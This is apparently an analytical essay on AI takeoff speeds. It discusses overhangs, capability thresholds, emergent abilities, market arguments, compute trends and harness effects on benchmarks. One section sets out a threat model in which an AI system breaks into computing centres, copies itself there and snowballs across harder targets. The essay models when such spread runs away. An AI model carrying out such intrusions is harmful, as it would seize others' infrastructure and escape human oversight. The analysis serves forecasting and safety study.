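The overhang makes the steps four times as large in both rows. With ten advances, each one raises efficiency by about a quarter and doubles the usable hardware, which gives a step of 0.4 years of progress. If the advances come a month apart, AI makes four years' progress in under a year, but no single step comes near a cutoff of two or three years. Only a single large advance combined with a large overhang passes that cutoff.

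The table supports the project's conclusion only because the ten small advances in it release the hardware gradually. Some obstacles can disappear all at once. If a government lifts a legal cap in one day, for example, the sudden change comes from the law rather than the software. Even then, developers have to build something with the hardware before capability changes.

### Steep thresholds

A threshold could plausibly cause the initial leap, because a small improvement near it has a large effect. Suppose a job takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%.

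The modelling project gives its own "cartoonish" example, in which more compute takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% on a test of prediction, in line with the old trend. The weaker model can write news articles but not much more, whereas the stronger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Economic usefulness therefore makes a huge jump even though the test score does not. The project raises the concern that nobody will know how usefulness grows with compute until AI is much closer to human level, because most of the evidence comes from tests of narrower skills.

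However, a steep threshold does not by itself produce a sudden jump. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step in the hundred-step job starts at 5% and halves every year. The share of jobs finished then rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. That is fast, but there are systems at each level along the way. If an overhang allows one new system to make a sixteenth as many mistakes as the last, the share goes directly from 0.6% to 73%. The overhang causes the sudden change, though the threshold makes it matter much more.

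A threshold in value may also attract investment well before anyone reaches it, which would spread the gain over time. Still, some thresholds might be so sharp that ordinary progress crosses them in a single step. The three most discussed candidates are general intelligence, hacking that spreads by itself, and abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans build cities and rockets. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, where adding the last necessary part makes a machine far more powerful. If so, a developer might cross the threshold with a small improvement, and the new system could then use a great deal of hardware that already exists.

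Yudkowsky and Soares now state the point more carefully. They say that the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was continuous, and gradual from humanity's point of view, but quick by the standards of evolution. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was quicker still, and other animals had no time to adapt meaningfully. They may well be right that gradual progress can be too fast to cope with, but by itself this argument supports a fast catch-up rather than a jump.

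AI Impacts doubts that even the speed tells us much about AI. Evolution selected for short-term survival and success in a group, not for science or engineering, and it's not clear that humans are far ahead of apes by that measure. People trying to produce human-like achievements could probably have found a design with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was somewhat worse than a human. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and other ways of sharing what they learn, which would make the difference between one human and one ape smaller than the difference between their societies.

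Christiano argues that if evolution had been selecting mainly for skill with technology, the gap between chimpanzees and humans would suggest that three times the compute and a little adjustment can hugely increase an AI's power. But a chimpanzee's life depends very little on that skill. Simple changes may have been available that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but natural selection would not have favored them. AI developers have a reason to keep such changes because they can sell the result.

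I find this objection strong about the size of the gap, but weaker as a positive reason to expect smooth progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction, arguing that evolution shows some gradual path to general intelligence exists, but that human developers might take a different one.

The essay mentions that an AI which suddenly acquired human-like understanding of language could read every existing book, releasing a huge overhang of knowledge at once. Language models have provided one partial test of this idea, and they progressed more gradually. GPT-3 and its successors trained on larger and larger amounts of text while their understanding of it was still patchy. The books were useful before the models had human-like comprehension, though that doesn't prove that every other skill on Russell's list will behave the same way.

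### Break-ins that make further break-ins possible

Other people's computers are also a kind of overhang for an AI system that can take them over. Suppose it breaks into a poorly defended computing centre through a software flaw or by tricking an employee. It runs more copies of itself there, or a larger version, and uses the extra capability to break into a better defended centre. It then repeats this with harder and harder targets.

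Let R be the average number of new centres the system breaks into from each one it holds before somebody shuts it out. If R is 0.9, each round of break-ins is smaller than the last, and a system that starts with one centre takes about ten in total, including the first, before the attack dies out. If R is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the hundredth round after the first centre would add about 13,800 new ones, if that many existed and nobody improved their defences. A modest improvement in hacking skill that moves R from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns a contained incident into a runaway one. If more hardware also makes the system a better hacker, R rises during the attack.

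A threshold, unlike an ordinary hardware overhang, avoids the predecessor argument. The slightly worse system exists, but it seizes ten data centres and then loses them, so nearly all of the overhang is left for its successor. A cautious system might not try if it expected defenders to catch it.

The slightly worse hackers still affect the outcome. Human criminals and weaker AI systems attack the easiest targets first, which gives the targets' owners a reason to fix the flaws. By the time a stronger system arrives, the easy centres it needed for its first few rounds may be secure. This objection assumes that hacking skill improves gradually. If it jumps, the stronger system may find the easy targets still open, but that jump would have come before the snowball and would need a separate explanation.

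Defenders might also discover the first break-in and shut the system down before it manages a second. Some AI systems could be much more reckless than people and try when R is well below 1, which would at least warn everyone else. Much depends on how fast defenders can react compared with the length of a round. If each round takes minutes and a repair takes weeks, it doesn't help much that repairs will eventually bring R down.

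If a system snowballed from one computing centre to thousands in a short time, a test of a single copy might show nothing new, just as when a trained model is copied. But what AI can do in the world would have changed suddenly.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

The third candidate comes from experiments on language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right on problems such as adding three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

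The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of this came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, scores 3%. At 80% accuracy per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. As accuracy per digit improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

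This is like the hundred-step job, but with five steps. It shows that researchers may be able to see an ability coming if they measure the parts. The sharp rise can still matter, because for some purposes the all-or-nothing score is the right one. An accountant, for example, has little use for a total with four correct digits out of five. *takes on takeoff* makes the general point that a continuous change in compute or loss can still produce a jump in something further downstream, such as accuracy on a task.

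Scoring may not be the whole explanation either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss rather than their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This held even with a continuous score. It suggests that some thresholds are real, and that once an earlier model has shown where a threshold is, developers can watch the loss approach it.

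Chance can also produce a sudden jump. In the 2025 paper *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times on artificial tasks, changing only the random seed. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not. The probability of learning the skill rose gradually with model size. A developer who trained one model of each size might still see a sudden breakthrough, because a failed run happened to come before a successful one. The largest commercial models are too expensive to train many times, so chance could well produce a real jump between one released model and the next. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the tasks were much simpler than the work people want from AI.

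A sudden gain in one ability need not make overall capability jump. Suppose an index averages scores on 50 tasks, and a model's score on each task jumps from 0 to 100 at a different amount of training compute. The index then rises only two points at a time, even though every task has a sharp threshold. This averaging may help explain why average benchmark performance has been fairly predictable from compute while performance on individual tasks has not.

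A large overhang can undo that smoothing. If a developer makes its next training run a hundred times larger and ten of the thresholds lie in that range, a single model raises the index by 20 points.

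## The market argument that visible slack is used gradually

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone makes a training run a hundred times larger than the last one, somebody else will almost certainly make one ten times larger. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. An investor who can see this has a strong reason to pay for the weaker system first. The same was true six months before that, and so on back to much weaker systems.

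The predecessor argument above was mainly about engineering, whereas this one is about money. A weaker system may be possible and still never appear, because nobody will pay for it. Spelled out, the market argument needs five premises:

1. The slack is visible. People know that it exists and roughly what it is worth.
2. Someone is able to use it.
3. Whoever uses it can keep enough of the gains.
4. Spending can rise in small steps.
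5. Each step pays something.

If all five are true, developers use slack about as fast as it forms, so a large overhang never builds up. If one exists for some other reason, developers use it in many small steps. Later sections cover slack that developers overlook or hide, and training runs, which are hard to buy in small pieces.

AI Impacts applied the idea to hardware, arguing that if extra hardware gives outsized gains, developers will already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time AI reaches any particular level. It would be surprising if they left such a cheap improvement until the end.

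Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares an unused overhang to a company that designs ever better products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. Only a company that cared unusually little about profit could make this mistake for so long, and AI companies care a lot about it.

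Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But according to Astral Codex Ten, he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the slower doubling would not come first.

### When only the last step pays

The fifth premise looks weak when a product is worth nothing until it passes a threshold. Suppose a gun with a longer range than the enemy's is worth $100 million to an army, and a gun that falls just short is worth nothing. A small improvement that still leaves the gun short doesn't pay for itself. It might seem that nobody would spend anything until one last cheap improvement was enough, and that whoever made it would then collect $100 million for almost nothing.

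That is unlikely if several armies can see the prize. Say the gun would cost $400 million to develop this year, and general progress in metalworking halves the cost every year. An army with no rivals could wait four years, pay $25 million and keep a gain of $75 million. An army that fears losing the race will start as soon as the cost falls below the $100 million the gun is worth, in a little over two years, and keep very little. Competition leads armies to spend most of what the prize is worth. By a similar rule of thumb, Christiano is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost, but not when the result is worth much less.

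The enemy still meets the new gun all at once, so this doesn't quite show that capability rises smoothly. But competition brings the gun forward by almost two years, to a time when only a large and expensive programme can build it, and a large programme is easier to notice than a small one. Competition also depends on the armies knowing roughly where the threshold is, because they wouldn't race to reach a slightly longer range if they didn't know it would win battles.

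### Insights that no investor can price

Yudkowsky disputed the market argument in online exchanges with Christiano in 2021. He thought a slightly worse system often came first, but that this often didn't matter. The slightly worse AI may not be the one whose exciting result persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Investors put their money into what has already worked, so a predecessor can appear and be replaced without using much of the slack.

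He also argued that a market can't put a price on an insight nobody has had. His example was Bitcoin. A year before it launched, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95% of the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. If the last step to very powerful AI is an insight of this kind, investors will not have paid for the steps in between, even if they would have liked to.

Regulation could keep weaker systems from earning money even if they exist. An AI that drives safely might have to wait years for permission to use the roads. Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. In that case, the profits supposed to pay for each small step would arrive too late.

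Christiano accepted that big jumps happen, but thought they happen mostly in fields where few people work and little money is at stake. As the stakes rise, investors put in speculative money well before anyone is sure of a profit, and the easy gains are made first. He expected any line of research that came close to transforming the world to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021.

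The two of them tested this on the game of Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's strongest program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put DeepMind eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and favorable test conditions, Christiano reduced the lead to roughly ten years.

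Ten years is enough to meet AI Impacts' cutoff for a jump, although DeepMind built up the lead over several versions of the program. Christiano's explanation was that Go had attracted very little investment. Individual programmers had made most of the earlier progress, and then a large laboratory with Google's money joined in. The slack was quite easy to see, but it went unused for years because a better Go program wasn't worth much to anyone. This is an example of what can happen when the fifth premise fails.

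Yudkowsky offered a second case from DeepMind's own area of research. EfficientZero, a 2021 program from outside the company, learned to play Atari games from very little experience. By one estimate, DeepMind's earlier program needed about four times as much experience to reach the same level. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not find another factor of four shocking. He also pointed out that few people had been trying to do well on this test. Yudkowsky replied that the research that leads to powerful AI might be just as neglected, since companies often fail to put much effort into a promising area.

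I think Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly arguing about different things. An undiscovered insight is not visible slack, so the market argument does not apply to it, and Yudkowsky's Bitcoin example does not weaken the argument about idle chips and unspent budgets. The more important question is how much of the distance to much stronger AI consists of things people can already see and buy. Christiano guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, about 10% of the progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, and less on the problems they care about most. That is not far from AI Impacts' 14%, though the two figures measure different things.

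He also said he would expect something closer to what Yudkowsky describes if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. In that case, everyone might see the slack, but the money would arrive too quickly for anyone to build the systems in between.

### Why financial markets leave gains unused

Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies even to visible slack. During the exchange, shares of companies connected with Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, were falling sharply, although he had read about the developer's troubles several weeks earlier. He asked why, if professional traders can react that late, we should expect companies to invest in AI early and smoothly.

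Economists have at least two explanations for why gains remain available in financial markets. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) starts from the fact that information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it, so people would stop gathering it and prices would no longer reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to cover that cost.

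The same problem arises in AI when somebody has to pay to find out whether a much larger model is worth having. OpenAI paid for GPT-3 and published the results, so its rivals learned from them for free. A company that expects this may prefer to let someone else go first. But the cheaper the test, the weaker this reason for leaving slack unused. GPT-3's training compute would have been a very small expense for Google or Microsoft, so the cost of the test alone can't explain why they left so much slack unused.

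In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied traders who can see that a price is wrong. These traders mostly use other people's money. If the price moves further from the true value before it recovers, the trader shows a loss and the backers may withdraw, which forces the trader to sell just when the opportunity is largest.

A research manager who believes in larger models can face a similar problem, because the board may cut the budget if the first expensive model disappoints, even though the unused chips are still there and the next model would have done well. Visible slack can therefore persist for years. Someone with patient backers might then use it up quite quickly, but even they can't buy a finished data centre in an afternoon, as a trader can buy shares.

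### How long an overhang lasts

Suppose developers could increase their use of some resource by a factor O, the size of the overhang, and that they actually multiply their use by g every year. They have used up the overhang after T years, when g^T = O. The absorption time T therefore comes from the same division of logarithms that earlier turned an overhang into years of progress:

T = ln(O) / ln(g)

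At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold overhang lasts ln(100) / ln(5) = 4.61 / 1.61, or about 2.9 years. Other combinations give:

| Size of overhang | Threefold growth a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

The formula treats the overhang as a fixed stock. In practice, the limit may rise while developers approach it, because chips get cheaper or budgets grow. If the limit rises by a factor c every year, the developers reach it when g^T = O × c^T, so

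T = ln(O) / ln(g / c)

With c at 1.5, the hundredfold overhang lasts 3.8 years instead of 2.9. If c is as large as g, developers never use up the overhang.

Using an overhang doesn't necessarily speed up progress. If training compute was already growing fivefold a year, developers who use a hundredfold overhang at that rate stay on the old trend for another 2.9 years. A fast catch-up would require them to increase training compute faster than before, and a jump would require them to put most of the overhang into a single model.

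### The forecast after GPT-3

Jones's July 2020 essay, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, is a useful test because it quantified the overhang and predicted how soon companies would use it. He expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger, with "timelines measured in months".

His case was mostly about money. He guessed that GPT-3 had cost OpenAI perhaps $10 million in labour, on top of the $5 million for compute. A $1 billion project would have taken very roughly 1% of the combined yearly budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft for research and capital equipment. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

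Jones thought the price of computing could also fall. GPT-3's estimated cost worked out to about $1,000 per petaflop-day, which is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. The cheapest suitable chips might in theory cut that to $25, though he doubted anyone would get that far. Altogether, he thought companies could plausibly train models 100 to 1,000 times larger in the very near term.

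Jones also considered what might stop them, and several of his points bear on the five premises. No law protects a trained model from imitation in the way a patent protects a drug, so competition might drive profits towards zero. He wasn't very worried about this, because there was so much human work for the models to replace. Connecting 500,000 chips would be much harder than connecting 500, and testing the methods for it might take longer than a few months. Nvidia could increase production, but not that quickly.

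His most interesting doubt was about the fifth premise. OpenAI's researchers expected the scaling law behind the GPT models to break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. If they had been right, most of the money available for larger models would have bought very little. A sensible company might therefore use an overhang gradually even if it could afford to use it all at once, training a model a few times larger and looking at the result before paying for the next one.

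By the following spring, nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and said events had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, which he took as the outer limit of "months", but thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He still believed in the overhang, but convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected.

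Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of the largest known models since then. The figures from GPT-4 onward are rough, because the companies did not publish their own.

| Model | Developer | Released | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 times |
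| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 times |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 160 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 times |

Even Jones's revised forecast was a little too fast. Eighteen months after his post, the largest known model had used about four times as much compute as GPT-3. The hundredfold increase came with Gemini Ultra, more than three years after the post, and the thousandfold increase took about five years. The scaling law did not fail at the amount of compute OpenAI's researchers had expected, since GPT-4 used more than twenty times that amount and was much better than GPT-3.

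Developers used the slack gradually. No model in the table used more than about ten times as much compute as the one above it, and other models used amounts in between. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, and the average through Grok 4 is almost the same. At that rate, according to the formula, a hundredfold overhang would take 3.2 years to absorb.

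Training compute grew more slowly after the supposed release of the overhang than before it. When Jones wrote, he put the doubling time at 3.5 months, which is almost elevenfold growth a year. At that pace, companies would have used a hundredfold overhang in a little under two years, but they took longer. Even the fastest stretch in the table, from PaLM to GPT-4, was between nine- and tenfold a year.

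However, this only partly supports the market argument, because the first premise was not really true in 2020. Anyone could see the budgets and the chips, but few people believed that a larger language model was worth $1 billion. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) recalls that many readers of the GPT-3 paper scoffed at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. When a reader of Jones's post asked why Google had not already built such a model, another replied that Google's laboratories didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. A perfectly efficient market would probably have moved sooner.

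The doubters changed their minds at different times, and then had to build data centres and learn to run them, which seems to have prevented a jump. The fourth premise explains much of this, since spending could rise in steps and, for practical reasons, more or less had to.

Spending has since grown far beyond what Jones described. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at roughly $490 million, about a hundred times his figure for GPT-3's compute. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital equipment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this pays for running models rather than training them, and developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest systems, so we can't infer the size of the largest training run of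 2026 from these budgets.

Nvidia reported about $41 billion of data-centre sales for the quarter in which Grok 4 came out. Grok 4 cost about 1% of that, the same share as Jones had estimated for GPT-3. By this rough measure, a run a hundred times larger was no less feasible in 2025 than in 2020, although developers had increased their largest runs more than a thousandfold. But companies now earn money by using many of the chips to answer customers' questions. Putting them all into one training run would mean giving up that income, which makes this slack much more expensive to use than the idle budgets of 2020.

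## When a different constraint starts to bind

After GPT-3, developers knew roughly how to use more chips but mostly lacked the conviction to buy them. A resource can also go unused because something else is scarce. A developer may have more chips than its software can use, or better software than its machines are fast enough to run. When the shortage ends, the unused resource becomes useful. Whether capability then jumps depends on how quickly the scarce input grows.

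### Capability as the smaller of two inputs

In the simplest model,

capability = min(H, S)

where H is hardware and S is software, in units chosen so that one unit of software can use one unit of hardware. Suppose both start at 1. Hardware doubles every year for five years while software stands still. H is then 32, S is 1, and capability is still 1. The overhang is 32-fold.

The same overhang can produce a fast catch-up or a sudden jump. If software now climbs from 1 to 32 over two years, capability climbs with it through 2, 4, 8 and 16, doubling two and a half times a year. If somebody finds a missing idea and software goes from 1 to 32 in a day, capability rises 32-fold in a day.

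Measuring the jump in years requires an earlier rate of software progress to compare it with. Suppose software had been doubling every five years, so that it stands at 2 when hardware reaches 32. A jump to 32 is then four doublings, or twenty years of progress at the old rate.

Without such a step, a change of constraint bends the capability curve, and in this model it can only bend it downwards. Suppose software grows fourfold a year and hardware twofold. While software is behind, capability also grows fourfold a year. Once software catches up, hardware becomes the constraint and capability growth drops to twofold a year. The curve bends upwards only if the scarce input speeds up. In the two-year climb above, software suddenly starts growing 5.7-fold a year. If it keeps that up while hardware goes on doubling every year, the absorption formula from the last section gives ln(32) / ln(5.7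 / 2), or about 3.3 years, until software catches up. Capability growth then slows to one doubling a year.

Nobody would buy chips for five years to leave them idle, so the stock usually builds up because people buy the chips for another purpose. For instance, people bought graphics chips for computer games long before AI researchers started using them.

### When one input can replace the other

The minimum is an extreme case, because it gives extra hardware no value at all while software is short. In practice, a developer with mediocre software can often get some of the way by running it on more machines. Economists describe this with a more general formula:

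capability = (a × H^r + (1 − a) × S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight a is the importance of hardware, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If hardware becomes 1% cheaper relative to software, developers who want a given capability at the lowest cost raise their ratio of hardware to software by σ percent. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the minimum. At σ = 1 it is a product, H^a × S^(1 − a), and as σ grows very large it approaches a weighted average.

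The table repeats the example with equal weights. Hardware grows from 1 to 32 over five years while software stays at 1, and then software moves to 32 in one step. The last column compares that step with the average pace of the previous five years.

| σ | Capability before the step | Size of the step | In years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 32-fold | No earlier progress to compare |
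| 0.5 | 1.9 | 16.5-fold | 21 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.7-fold | 5 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 2.9-fold | 2.2 |
| Very large | 16.5 | 1.9-fold | 1.2 |

Easy substitution shrinks the jump in two ways. Developers have already got some use out of the extra hardware, so less is left to gain. They have also been making faster progress in the meantime, so a given gain equals fewer years of progress. The same 32-fold step in software equals 21 years of progress at one elasticity of substitution and about two years at another.

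The usual measure of effective compute is a simple product, which amounts to assuming that σ is 1. The true value is unclear, and economists have mostly tried to estimate it for a related pair, researchers and compute, which matters for automated AI research. σ probably depends on how long people have to adapt. A team that runs short of memory can't do much about it overnight, but in a few months it can rewrite its program to need less.

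### Speed that did not show in the record

Sometimes the scarce input only has to pass a threshold, and then another quality that has been improving unnoticed has its full effect. Grace found this pattern in two of the historical jumps listed earlier, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Their record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, a gain of 0.3 knots a year. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach 26 knots, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, planes gained speed and range without affecting the crossing record. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic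 passenger travel* puts this jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The speed of planes did not jump that year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the airspeed record made only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' plane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. Planes would then have overtaken ships early, and the ocean-crossing speed record would have started to rise faster without much of a jump.

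A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew flew across the Atlantic in several hops. The longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, so a good liner would have been faster. Although the engineering was close to success, the flight was of almost no use for the record.

Physics made the jump much harder to avoid with the missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about 5 kilometres a second, and its average speed over the ground is then about 6,900 knots. Grace's estimate is 7,000. At half the launch speed, the missile would cover only a quarter of the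 distance.

The first missile able to cross the ocean had to be fast. When the Soviet R-7 was first tested successfully in August 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile's speed at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The record could have stayed smooth only if planes had reached such speeds before missiles could cross the ocean, either because planes improved faster or because rockets improved more slowly.

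Someone could have forecast this jump from rocket speeds, though not from the crossing record itself. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and the formula gives the speed at which a rocket can reach another continent. An observer who plotted rocket speeds would have known that the record was about to jump, and roughly how far.

Measures with a sharp entry condition may be especially prone to jumps. Four of the ten large, robust events in AI Impacts' search came from its three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Two of those four were telegraph cables, which are useless unless they reach the far shore.

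In AI, the length of job that a system can finish alone may play the same role as range. Suppose a model works fifty times as fast as a person but can't finish any job that would take a person more than a day. It therefore doesn't affect the record time for a certain forty-hour programming job. Its successor is no faster but can finish the job, and the record falls from 40 hours to 48 minutes.

But hops are more useful here than they were over the Atlantic. A programmer could divide the job into pieces for the older model and spend perhaps eight hours checking and joining them. The record would then already be 8.8 hours, and the new model would improve on it elevenfold rather than fiftyfold. How well people can make up for what a system can't do will vary a lot from job to job.

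### How o1 put spare inference compute to use

Before 2024, many users could have paid for far longer answers than their models could use well. Repeated attempts used some of the spare inference compute, but much longer chains of reasoning did not help much because the models lacked the skill to use them.

OpenAI's o1 acquired that skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two curves showing accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated their slopes in October 2025. He found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase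 in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. These figures are approximate because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

Ord separated two effects of reinforcement learning. It made a model somewhat better at a fixed length of answer, and it let the model benefit from much longer chains of reasoning, about thirty times as long in one comparison. He found that most of the gain came from the longer chains. Going by the slope of OpenAI's curve, thirty times as much thinking would raise a model's AIME score by about 44 percentage points.

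Ord guesses that teaching the scarce skill, in the first round of reinforcement learning, added only about 1% to the cost of training. So a small expense made a large stock of compute usable, which is close to the step in the minimum model. Even so, o1-preview was only 0.3 to 1.7 years ahead of trend on the ECI, depending on the trend chosen. One likely reason is that the index includes many tasks where long reasoning helps less than it does in competition mathematics.

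Price also limits how much of this slack anyone uses. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra thinking in every answer. Ord points out that the leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so they could not easily multiply that spending by thirty.

Later models brought more of the gain. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 would have needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount. Ord also cites estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. A fixed rate of exchange like this corresponds to σ = 1 in the formula above, with a weight of 0.6 on training and 0.4 on inference. The rate can hold only while the model can use the extra thinking, and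 o1 could use more of it than earlier models.

Ord expected the cost of reinforcement learning to become a constraint and slow progress. Developers had started with so little of it that they could increase it about a millionfold without more than doubling the total cost of training. But judging by xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025, reinforcement learning now took as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

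The ECI does not show that slowdown yet. The record score was still rising at about 14 points a year in September 2026, nearly a year after Ord wrote. His argument about cost may still be right for the methods of 2025. Developers could have found more efficient methods since, or made progress by other means, but the ECI measures only results, so we can't use it to determine which happened.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

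The harness, which is the software around a trained model, can also be the binding constraint. It controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. A good test of the harness's importance is to change nothing else. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this in September 2026 with OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games with no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score for a level is (human actions ÷ model actions)², capped at 100%, and later levels count for more (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). At launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.37%.

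ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, with costs here to the nearest thousand dollars:

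| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

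Astra did far better in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run. When it solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in the second and finished 3.7 times as fast. The gain with o1 required buying more compute, whereas here the unused capacity was information that the model had already produced and the first harness discarded.

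Memory seems to have been the constraint. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

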